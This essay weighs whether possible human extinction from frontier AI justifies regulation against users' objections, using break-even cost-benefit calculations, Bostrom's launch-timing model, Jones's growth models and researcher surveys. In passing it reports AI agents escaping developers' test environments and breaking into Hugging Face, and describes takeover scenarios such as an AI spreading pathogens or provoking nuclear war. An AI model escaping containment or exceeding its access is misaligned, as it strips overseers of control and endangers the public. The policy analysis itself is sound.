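# Does the possibility of human extinction justify regulating frontier AI over users' objections?

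## The argument and its premises

A frontier AI system is a model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. A few companies build such systems, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Some AI researchers, including people who run or work for these companies, believe that later systems could kill every human being. A number of scientists, campaigners and legislators conclude from this possibility that governments should restrict the most capable systems even when users and developers object. Their opponents reply that the danger is speculative, that the rules would not work, or that the rules would burden people who have done nothing wrong.

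### Four premises

The case for restriction depends on four claims.

1. Frontier AI might cause human extinction, with a chance that is not negligible.
2. That loss is so great and so final that large costs are worth bearing to avoid it.
3. The proposed rules would lower the chance.
4. The burden on users and developers is smaller than the risk removed, and it is fair to impose it.

Writers who make this argument in public tend to focus on the danger, but the claims about the rules matter just as much. A rule's burden has to be weighed against the risk the rule removes, which may be only a small part of the total risk. If the chance of extinction were one in ten, and a rule left it at one in ten, preventing extinction would not justify any burden the rule imposed, however terrible extinction would be. The claims about the danger and the size of the loss stay the same whichever rule a government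 proposes, but the claims about effect and burden need a new defence each time, so the argument can succeed for a testing law and fail for a ban.

Fairness matters to the argument because extinction would kill people who never used a chatbot, and a company and its customers cannot consent for them. A motorcycle buyer, by contrast, mostly risks their own life and can consent to that. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue in *Frontier AI Regulation* that guardrails should keep innovation from imposing "excessive negative externalities on society". Negative externalities is the economists' term for harms that fall on outsiders. The same reasoning applies to people whom a rule would hurt. A patient who waits longer for a drug that AI would have found is also an outsider to the decision, so the fourth premise has to count the harm to that patient.

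(Anderljung and colleagues also define a frontier model partly by its danger, as one that could threaten public safety severely. Defining the frontier by capability alone is safer for this argument, since the danger is the thing in dispute.)

People who make the argument often add that nobody is free to own an atomic bomb. Daalder makes this point most clearly in *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* Private companies may not build, own or sell nuclear weapons, and civilian nuclear technology is subject to international licensing and inspection, yet a company may develop something that its own chief executive calls comparably dangerous. The precedent shows that societies already accept a total ban on private ownership of things that are dangerous enough. This supports the fourth premise and is a good reply to anyone who thinks such bans are wrong in principle, but it cannot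 show that AI is that dangerous. For that, Daalder relies on a different kind of evidence, "the testimony of its own builders".

A reader can accept everything Daalder writes about bombs and still reject the first premise, or accept the premise without relying on the comparison with bombs. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for mandatory testing in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* by comparing AI with cars, airplanes and drugs. He reserves the comparison with "weaponizable nuclear materials" for a stage that AI may reach later. An article in the magazine Persuasion calls the nuclear comparison too mild, because a bomb is a tool in human hands while a superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field) would pursue its own objectives. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects the comparison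 as a basis for policy because AI is a general-purpose technology.

### Extinction, lesser catastrophes and loss of power

Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. Many of the disasters that people discuss as extinction risks would fall well short of that. Amodei warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and possibly cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) adds that the resulting attacks on power grids, water systems and banks could kill people without ending humanity, and that some experts find a takeover of the whole internet far-fetched. A disaster on that scale would be an excellent reason to regulate AI, but it would be the same kind of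 reason that supports aviation safety, because survivors could rebuild and change the rules. The second premise depends on a disaster that leaves no survivors.

A permanent loss of human power, in which people survive but can never again decide their own future, falls between the two. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described something close to it, a false utopia in which "things essential to human flourishing have been irreversibly lost" (quoted in CityNews). Writers often conflate this outcome with extinction. For example, Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported a warning from the safety researcher Paul Christiano that a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" could come very soon, with a probability worth taking seriously. Christiano's words don't mention extinction, although the headline does. A permanent loss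 of control fits the second premise nearly as well as extinction does, because nobody could reverse it, but someone can expect it without expecting everyone to die.

There are two routes to these outcomes. One is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes in ways people cannot stop or reverse. This does not require malice. In Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, an AI tasked with making paper clips turns the whole Earth into paper clip factories, and humans are merely in the way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Gulf News that a future system that finds humans obstructing its goals might use robots to make and spread new pathogens, or might hack early-warning systems and talk people into nuclear war.

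Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool. CityNews describes a 2025 RAND report that imagined an attack on several places at once with novel pathogens, with humans in charge throughout. The RAND researchers also judged that AI could not currently cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards, though this could change if militaries built AI into their decision-making. Russell does not think current systems pose an existential danger, and expects misuse to be the larger risk over the next year or two.

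The difference between the routes is important to the case for overriding users, because the measures that affect users are mostly aimed at misuse, while the warnings of extinction are chiefly about loss of control. A safeguard, meaning a measure in or around a model that blocks, limits or redirects some requests, can stop a customer from getting help with a pathogen. It does nothing about a system that escapes from its developer's test environment before any customer has used it. Daalder recounts that agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped this way in the summer of 2026.

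### From one sentence in 2023 to the warnings of 2026

In March 2023 an open letter, signed by Elon Musk among others, called for a six-month moratorium on the next generation of AI systems. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a signed statement of 22 words. *Statement on AI Risk* declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to its preamble, it was meant to open up discussion and to make it common knowledge how many experts took the most severe risks seriously.

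Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed the statement, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that leaders from Meta did not. Fortune (2023) pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had criticised the March letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", then signed this statement, which had hardly more nuance. The statement was easier to sign because it named no rule. It asserts the first premise and relies on the second, but it doesn't address whether any particular law would help or whom it would burden. A person could therefore sign it in good faith and oppose every AI bill since.

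Critics of the extinction-risk statement mostly attacked its priorities. Chirag Shah of the University of Washington, in TechTarget's *A look at 'risk of extinction from AI' statement*, compared focusing on extinction to building fallout shelters while people go hungry, because bias and discrimination in AI systems were already doing harm. Sarah Kreps of Cornell read the statement as a precaution against a danger nobody yet understood. These positions conflict less than they seem to, since Shah's complaint is about the order in which to deal with AI's harms, and a government can pass laws on both current harms and extinction risk.

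Open calls for prohibition came later. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, published a Statement on Superintelligence. The statement, quoted in *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely.

The companies' positions also shifted, though less far. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. By 2026 AI was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Gulf News, more than 1,000 technology employees asked Washington in July to support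 a coordinated slowdown, and in August OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone. Some colleagues endorsed his warning, and Amodei published his essay within days of the resignation.

The positions of 2023 then reversed. The industry was asking for limits, and the two governments best placed to impose them were declining to do so. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei's proposal, while President Trump refused a slowdown and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold China back.

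### From disclosure to moratorium

"Regulating frontier AI" covers measures that differ enormously in what they would take from an ordinary user.

Disclosure is the mildest form of regulation considered here. It requires developers to publish their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents, as laws in California and New York already do in some form. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, summarised in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, would add a risk report at least every six months and a 15-day deadline for reporting serious incidents. Users would lose almost nothing, because the same model would be released on the same day and answer in the same way.

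Under mandatory testing, outside evaluators examine a model before release, and the government may block it if it fails. Amodei would test for dangers in cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Anthropic would apply the duties only to developers who train models with more than 10^25 floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOP) and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Users would wait longer for new models, as they did in 2026 when national security concerns delayed releases from Anthropic and OpenAI. They could also lose a model they already rely on, since Amodei wants the government to be able to reverse a release as well as block one. A model that passes may also come with heavier safeguards, which block some harmless requests by mistake (false positives).

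Under a licensing regime, nobody may train or release a model without official permission. Anderljung and colleagues consider licences for deployment and possibly for development, while warning about overregulation. Russell wants a regime like those for aviation, medicine and water supply. Users would mainly lose choice. A small developer may not be able to afford the licensing process. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or change them, would be hard to license because no regulator can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Hinton would ban large open-weight models, and told Balakrishnan and McIntyre, in *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says*, that releasing them "is like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack".

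Limits on the growth of capabilities apply in the laboratory, during development. Amodei calls these limits pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability, without stopping training, so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a speed limit on AI that builds better AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a version in which a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Users would keep everything they have and would still get better models, only later. The loss from that delay is real, even though nobody can identify the person who suffers it. Amodei's father, for example, died of a disease that became curable a few years afterwards.

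How much a moratorium burdens users depends mostly on where it sets the limit on development. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders propose to outlaw superintelligence permanently, which would leave present chatbots alone and deny users only what might come after. In *Taking control*, Miotti (2025) proposes to prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, roughly the scale of the original ChatGPT, everywhere except in a single international institution. Miotti argues that this would leave the vast majority of AI work untouched, which was a reasonable expectation when ChatGPT was new. But the cap is a tenth of the computing power at which Anthropic's framework would begin to impose any requirements. Users might keep models that already exist, but no company could lawfully train a replacement of the same size. The name of a measure is therefore a poor guide to its burden, and a testing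 law with a low threshold and a strict regulator could also burden users more than a ban on superintelligence would.

### Which evidence bears on which premise

Humanity has never gone extinct, so the first premise cannot rest on a historical frequency. It depends on expert judgement, experiments that test how models behave, and incidents outside the laboratory. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told Gulf News that percentage estimates of doom are "absolutely unscientific". That seems right about the method, but it does not show that the danger is small, because rejecting every estimate also removes the grounds for calling the chance negligible. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI risk council, went further in CityNews, calling the arguments "sci-fi" that helps the laboratories recruit. His criticism is a reason to discount predictions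 by the companies' leaders and staff. It is a weaker reason to discount a logged break-in, but an incident involving a present system is only indirect evidence about a future one that could kill everybody.

The second premise is partly arithmetic and partly a value judgement. One can calculate the smallest reduction in risk that would justify a given burden, but only after deciding how much humanity's survival is worth and whether to count people not yet born.

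The evidence on the third premise comes from the texts of draft laws and the record of earlier controls, especially nuclear ones. That record is mixed. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute, supports a ban on superintelligence partly because avoiding nuclear disaster took so much luck even with humans in command. Some people who fully accept the danger reject this premise. *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), a column in The Irish Times, concludes that AI is definitely dangerous, that governments should certainly try to regulate it, and that the attempt will probably fail. Hinton thinks it is no longer feasible to slow AI's spread because the economic incentives to speed up are too strong.

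Users' complaints, developers' conduct, opinion polls and the question of who writes the rules all bear on the fourth premise. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Amodei's company is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. If the leading firms draft the limits, the result may be regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain, and the burden would then fall on their rivals and customers. Polls can show whether most people would accept a rule, but the people with the most to lose from it may be a small minority of respondents.

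## Weighing a small chance of extinction against the cost of rules

Governments already put a price on small chances of death. Before a US agency requires safer cars or cleaner air, it estimates how many deaths the rule would prevent and multiplies that number by a standard dollar value. The same method can show how much a rule on frontier AI would have to lower extinction risk to be worth its cost. This is useful because it doesn't require an estimate of the total risk, which people disagree about widely.

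### The break-even risk reduction

Suppose that a rule costs C dollars, that extinction would kill N people, and that a government will spend up to V dollars to prevent one death. If the rule lowers the chance of extinction by some amount, it prevents that amount times N deaths on average, and each of those is worth V dollars. The break-even risk reduction, the smallest cut in extinction risk that would make the rule worth its cost, is therefore:

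break-even risk reduction = C ÷ (N × V)

V is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks, and does not measure what anybody's life is really worth. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. The Stanford economist Charles Jones reports in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025) that US agencies use values of about $10 million or more.

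Take a set of rules that would cost the United States $1 trillion in total. There are about 340 million Americans, so N × V is $3.4 quadrillion, and the break-even risk reduction is 0.029 percentage points, or 1 chance in 3,400. With a value of $13 million per life it is 0.023 points. For one person, this means giving up about $2,900 to avoid a 1 in 3,400 chance of death. That is roughly the risk an average American runs of dying in a car accident over three years, going by a comparison that Shulman and Thornley make in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

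A trillion dollars is about 3.5% of one year's US output. Jones puts the loss from reduced economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic at nearly 4%, so rules this expensive would be a serious burden, but not an unprecedented one. If they cost $1 trillion every year for a decade, the break-even would be ten times higher, at 0.29 percentage points. But Americans are only about 4% of the people extinction would kill. A national agency would normally count only American deaths, which makes the threshold higher than if it counted everyone's.

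C also has to include the products that companies never launch and the discoveries that the rules delay, as well as paperwork and testing. Some of those losses are easier to count in lives than in dollars.

### Counting delay in lives

According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), about 170,000 people die every day. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of a world population of 8.2 billion. Suppose that AI would eventually prevent a tenth of these deaths, and that a rule delayed this by one year. About 6.2 million more people would die because of the delay. To prevent as many expected deaths as it caused, the rule would have to cut extinction risk by 6.2 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.076 percentage points. This calculation doesn't depend on the value assigned to a life, because both sides are measured in lives.

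The calculation also holds if the medical benefits build up slowly. If the rule pushes the whole build-up back by a year, the total loss is one year of benefits at their eventual level. The assumption that AI would prevent a tenth of deaths is a guess. If it would prevent only a hundredth, the break-even falls to 0.0076 percentage points, and if it would prevent all of them, the break-even rises to 0.76. A rule on frontier training might also delay medicine by less than it delays the next model, since researchers could keep using existing models. If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, a single 90-day wait, like those in proposals for pacing, would need to cut the risk by at most 0.019 percentage points to break even.

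But delay alone doesn't reduce the risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) considers a parent who could slow science by a year and so postpone a period in which new technology gives everyone an extra chance of dying each year. That delay directly benefits people by giving them one more year without the extra danger. If the danger from AI comes mostly at one moment, when somebody first builds a superintelligence, postponing that moment by a year gives people another year of life but doesn't make the moment less dangerous unless somebody uses the year to make the system safer.

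Delay could also raise extinction risk from other sources. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that a safe superintelligence could protect people from dangers such as engineered diseases, so postponing it leaves them exposed for longer. McAleese concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if AI is a large part of it, and to raise it if AI is a small part. The required reduction of at least 0.076 points therefore applies to extinction risk from all causes combined.

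### People not yet born

Both examples count only people who are alive now. Counting future people too lowers the break-even, because extinction would also prevent their lives. Jones considers a modest version, with one future generation as large as the present one. A newborn has about twice as much life ahead as a 40-year-old, so the value at stake triples, and the break-even for the trillion-dollar rules falls from 0.029 percentage points to about 0.01. With a thousand future people for every living one, each counted equally, it falls to about 1 chance in 3.4 million.

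The effect on the delay calculation is similar, because a year's delay would lead to deaths mainly among people already alive, while extinction would also prevent all future lives. Bostrom noted in 2003 that if future people count fully, even a very long delay that lowers the risk of extinction can be right in theory.

The number of future people we should expect depends partly on the other ways humanity might end. If other causes carried a 1% chance of extinction every year, humanity could expect to last only about another hundred years, and saving it from AI would save far fewer than the trillions of lives sometimes cited. Economists give later benefits less weight partly because people might not be alive to receive them. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) concludes from this that the more extinction risk a planner acknowledges, the less incentive the planner has to prevent it.

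Since counting possible people is a value judgement, the case for a rule is stronger if it passes without them.

### Growth against extinction

The break-even formula counts AI's lost benefits against regulation. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones instead calculates how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for the growth AI might bring. In the simpler of two models, running advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones calls such risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show how the tradeoff works.

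A planner in this model should keep the AI running as long as a year's growth is worth more than the life it puts at risk. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption. That is below the model's ratio of growth to risk, which is ten, so the planner should start the AI. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The planner should stop the AI when a year of life becomes worth ten times a year's consumption.

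How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The planner then runs the AI for 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and humanity faces a one in three chance of extinction. Jones prefers another standard assumption, that wellbeing has an upper limit however much people consume. With a moderate version of it (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), the planner stops after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio of growth to risk is only five, and under either assumption the planner never runs the AI.

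Jones's second model uses a one-time risk of extinction instead of an annual one. With the same ceiling on wellbeing, a permanent rise in growth from 2% to 10% a year justifies a risk of at most 4.9%, and even infinite consumption justifies only 7.1%. If AI would also halve the death rate, the acceptable risk for the faster growth rises to 29%. This is because longer life, like avoiding extinction, gives people more years to live, and extra years don't lose value the way extra income does.

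Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI brings this medical benefit. Without the benefit, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because there is more to lose. With it, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because all later generations would live longer too. However, the model compares using AI immediately with never using it, and most people born after a ten-year delay would still get the longer lives. The 90% figure is therefore a strong argument against a permanent ban on superintelligence but a very weak one against pacing. Jones says it may be best to wait until the risk can fall no further, but leaves that option out of the model. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, adds the possibility of a pause for safety work and of economic growth without advanced AI. This growth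 weakens the case for accepting high risks, because people who wait get richer anyway.

### How much to spend on safety

In the 2025 paper, Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks what share of output a country should spend on making it safer. If a life is worth $10 million, an American should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's output per person, to remove a 1% risk of death. In the baseline case, Jones assumes that the risk is 1% over ten years, that spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it, and that no amount of spending could remove more than half.

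Jones finds that the best level of spending in this case is 15.8% of output every year. To allow for uncertainty, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different inputs, drawing the extinction risk from between 0 and 2%. The best level averaged 8.1% of output and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very low or the spending did too little to reduce it. Jones gives no weight to future generations in any of these results.

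These figures may be too large, judging by the break-even formula. At $85,000 of output per person, spending 15.8% a year for ten years costs each American about $134,000. In the baseline case this lowers extinction risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life, or a quarter of what is spent. The error seems to be that the March 2025 draft compares ten years of spending with a life valued in single years of consumption. This doesn't affect Jones's simpler point that removing a 1% risk completely would be worth about $100,000 a person. But it doesn't follow that a country should pay such sums for a programme that removes only a small part of the risk, and the programme's effectiveness is the input for which Jones has the least evidence.

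### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom's paper gives the most developed calculation on the other side. It starts from the premise that doing without superintelligence isn't safe either, because everyone alive will die of something. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, and counts only the interests of people who already exist.

The simplest version assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure aging and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years, so launching immediately would raise it as long as the chance of killing everyone is below 97%. That limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

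Those figures compare launching now with never launching. The results are less extreme when Bostrom allows for waiting while researchers make the system safer. The table shows how long it is best to wait, given the initial risk and the share of the remaining risk that each year of safety work removes.

| Risk removed each year | 5% risk at start | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
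| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

Waiting is right, roughly, as long as a year of safety work lowers the risk of extinction by more than the share of people who die that year. Bostrom models a remaining life of 40 years by assuming that one person in 40, or 2.5%, dies every year. Only 0.76% of people actually die each year, because most are far from old age. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting removes about 2 percentage points of risk. With Bostrom's death rate, that barely justifies waiting, so the best wait is only eight months. With the real death rate in the same formula, it is about ten years. If the risk starts at 5% or less and safety progresses at the same rate, the advice is still to launch immediately.

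Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after a system is built and before anyone deploys it, because researchers can learn more from the finished system than from its weaker predecessors. He therefore favours moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing for some months or a few years, which is nearly the opposite of a moratorium on training. In another version of the model, developers test the system repeatedly and launch it when the results are good enough. Testing improved the expected outcome in all eight scenarios, by up to 3.6%, although the tests could not reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. A law requiring tests could follow this approach more easily than a fixed-length moratorium could, provided that officials base launch decisions on the results.

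These results apply to the average person, but people's interests conflict. The old and the sick gain most from an early launch because they may not live to see a late one, while the young have more time to wait. The poor also have less to lose and more to gain than the well-off. People's views don't always follow their interests, though. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström gives his age as 58, which by this reasoning is old enough to gain from some hurry, yet he calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

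On the online forum LessWrong, a critic of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that it assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems, and that people will still quote it in favour of developing AI quickly. Bostrom replied that counting only existing people is one part of a more complex view, and not the view he would endorse all things considered. He also writes in the paper that it doesn't support any particular policy. The paper is still useful against a common argument for restriction, that no sane person would accept a 10% chance of extinction for any benefit. Someone who expects to die within a year and cares only about people now alive might reasonably accept that risk.

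### Precaution when a loss is final

Some people would rather not average over outcomes when one of them is extinction. The precautionary principle holds that uncertainty about a grave or irreversible harm is not a good reason to put off preventing it. Part of its appeal is that a government can repeal restrictions on AI if the danger turns out to be imaginary, though the country will have lost some years of benefits. If the government makes no rule and the danger is real, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. Jones cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who show that delaying the adoption of a transformative technology can be best when its harms are irreversible.

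In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson defends maximin, a strict form of precaution that chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Tokson would apply it when a new technology creates a catastrophic risk that is more than trivial and that nobody can quantify.

Maximin gives a clear answer only if the rule removes the worst outcome. A country that restricts AI might still die out because another country builds it, or because of a pandemic that AI would have helped to stop. Extinction is then the worst outcome of both policies, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either. The principle also has to exclude trivial risks, since it would otherwise forbid anything that could conceivably end the world, and deciding which risks are trivial requires estimating their probability. Precaution may justify giving extinction extra weight,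 but regulators still have to judge how likely extinction is and how much a rule would help.

Rules can be hard to reverse too. Bostrom warns that a temporary pause might become permanent, or that enforcing it might require a powerful control apparatus that remains after it is no longer needed. Deaths from curable diseases during a pause are also irreversible. If irreversibility is the reason for caution, it favours restrictions that expire unless a legislature renews them over restrictions that last until a new law ends them.

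### Can governments act on unreliable probabilities?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) reject the probabilities that usually go into these calculations. They consider how a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI or anything much like it. Astronomers can calculate the risk from a large asteroid because they know the physics and have observed many small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, and informed people's estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

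A good forecasting record does little to support an estimate of extinction risk either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that this forecaster was worse. Someone could therefore exaggerate rare dangers enormously and still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject", so those who want restrictions have to justify their estimates.

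Tokson answers that this principle would invalidate many existing laws. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities. Tokson also argues that the parts of an extinction scenario have precedents. AI systems already outperform people at particular tasks, some have pursued goals that their designers did not intend, and more capable species have driven less capable ones extinct. A forecaster can estimate the chance of each part and multiply the estimates.

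Tokson is right that uncertainty alone is not a reason to do nothing, but multiplying estimates makes them look more certain than they are. If each of three guesses could be three times too high, their product could be 27 times too high. Uncertainty is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. As one reader commented under their essay, that is the kind of confident forecast they tell governments not to trust.

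The break-even formula settles part of this dispute, because a government doesn't need to know the risk exactly. As Shulman and Thornley also point out, it is often enough to know that a risk exceeds some low value. The next table shows the lowest total extinction risk at which a rule would be worth its cost to the United States, if each life is valued at $10 million and only living Americans are counted.

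| Total cost of the rule | If it removes 1% of the risk | If it removes 10% | If it removes half |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.003% | 0.0003% | 0.00006% |
| $100 billion | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.006% |
| $1 trillion | 3% | 0.3% | 0.06% |
| $10 trillion | 29% | 3% | 0.6% |

A disclosure law that costs $1 billion and removes a hundredth of the danger is worth having if the risk is above about 1 in 34,000. Few people who take the risk at all seriously would put it lower. A moratorium that costs $10 trillion and removes a tenth of the danger is worth having only if the risk is above about 3%, and informed people disagree about whether it is. The unreliability of the estimates is therefore a strong objection only to expensive rules. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves similarly recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

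They have since made their case without relying on forecasting, in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but say it needs a stronger justification when a rule burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, bypasses normal lawmaking, or has a less restrictive alternative. Their preferred alternative is resilience, such as finding security flaws in hospitals and power grids before attackers do, or screening orders for synthetic DNA. This is a good answer to many kinds of misuse, but less obviously to a superintelligence that escapes human control, since their examples all involve attacks by people.

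### Does an enormous loss justify any cost?

Narayanan and Kapoor also compare the argument from extinction to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. They say the argument implies that if extinction is bad enough, preventing it should always be everyone's top priority, however weak the evidence.

Shulman and Thornley want governments to spend far more on preventing catastrophes, but they agree that the argument justifies too much if it treats the loss of all future generations as overwhelmingly bad. By that reasoning, a government should impose extreme costs on its citizens for minuscule reductions in risk, which no democratic electorate would accept. They propose that governments use ordinary cost-benefit analysis and count only people alive now.

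With that limit, the calculation can show that a rule isn't worth its cost. Cutting extinction risk by one in a million would be worth $3.4 billion to the United States, so it would not justify a rule that cost $1 trillion. Cutting the risk by a full percentage point would be worth $34 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. That would justify very harsh measures, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear, but only if the risk was at least that large and the measures removed a full point of it. The method is also less reliable at this scale, because the $10 million figure comes from what people pay to avoid small dangers, and nobody can pay more than they have.

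### If the rule does not work

The formula gives the reduction in risk that a rule must achieve, but it cannot show that the rule will achieve it. Even a careful estimate of the value of a life cannot make up for a wrong guess about how much the rule will reduce risk.

Rules can even increase the risk of extinction. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could make things worse. Development might move to less scrupulous countries or into secret military programmes. Computer hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. A pause that comes too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to accept another when it matters.

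A supporter of a rule who admits these possibilities has to average over them. Suppose a trillion-dollar rule has a 60% chance of lowering extinction risk by 0.1 points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. On average it lowers the risk by 0.02 points, which is below the break-even of 0.029. The rule falls short even though it is more likely to help than to harm and would be well worth its cost if it worked. With a 65% chance of success, the average reduction would be 0.03 points, just enough to justify the cost.

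## Experts' estimates of the chance of extinction

A very expensive rule, such as a $10 trillion moratorium, may be worth its cost only if the chance of extinction is at least about 3%. Informed people's estimates range from far below 3% to far above it, partly because they disagree about AI and partly because different people were asked about different outcomes.

### The AI Impacts survey

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method. The results of the latest survey, from 2024, appeared only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. About 10% replied,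 and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed respondents it had invited by mistake.

AI Impacts asked researchers how likely "future AI advances" were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Other researchers answered one of two variants of the question. Across all three versions, 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

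The question covers both extinction and disempowerment, and it sets no deadline. A researcher who puts extinction at 1% could still answer 30% because they think AI might leave people alive but powerless. Each answer is therefore an upper limit on that researcher's estimate of the chance of extinction.

The median had been 5% in 2023, so it doubled in little more than a year, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small share of them become more worried. The mean was well above the median in both rounds because a minority gave very high answers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, found that the middle 90% of the 2023 answers ran from 0% to 70%. With answers spread this widely, a single figure of 10% is a poor summary of what AI researchers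 think.

The wording of the question also seems to affect estimates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the three versions used in 2023. One replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and another added "within the next 100 years". In the journal version of that paper, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave a chance of at least 10%, depending on the version. The question about loss of control produced the highest share, even though extinction through loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances of any kind. Different people answered each version, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but describing a specific cause seems to have raised the estimates.

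The 2024 round contains a much larger effect of this kind, with answers 56 years apart for two descriptions that are nearly the same. The researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when all occupations could be automated, the date for even odds was 2098.

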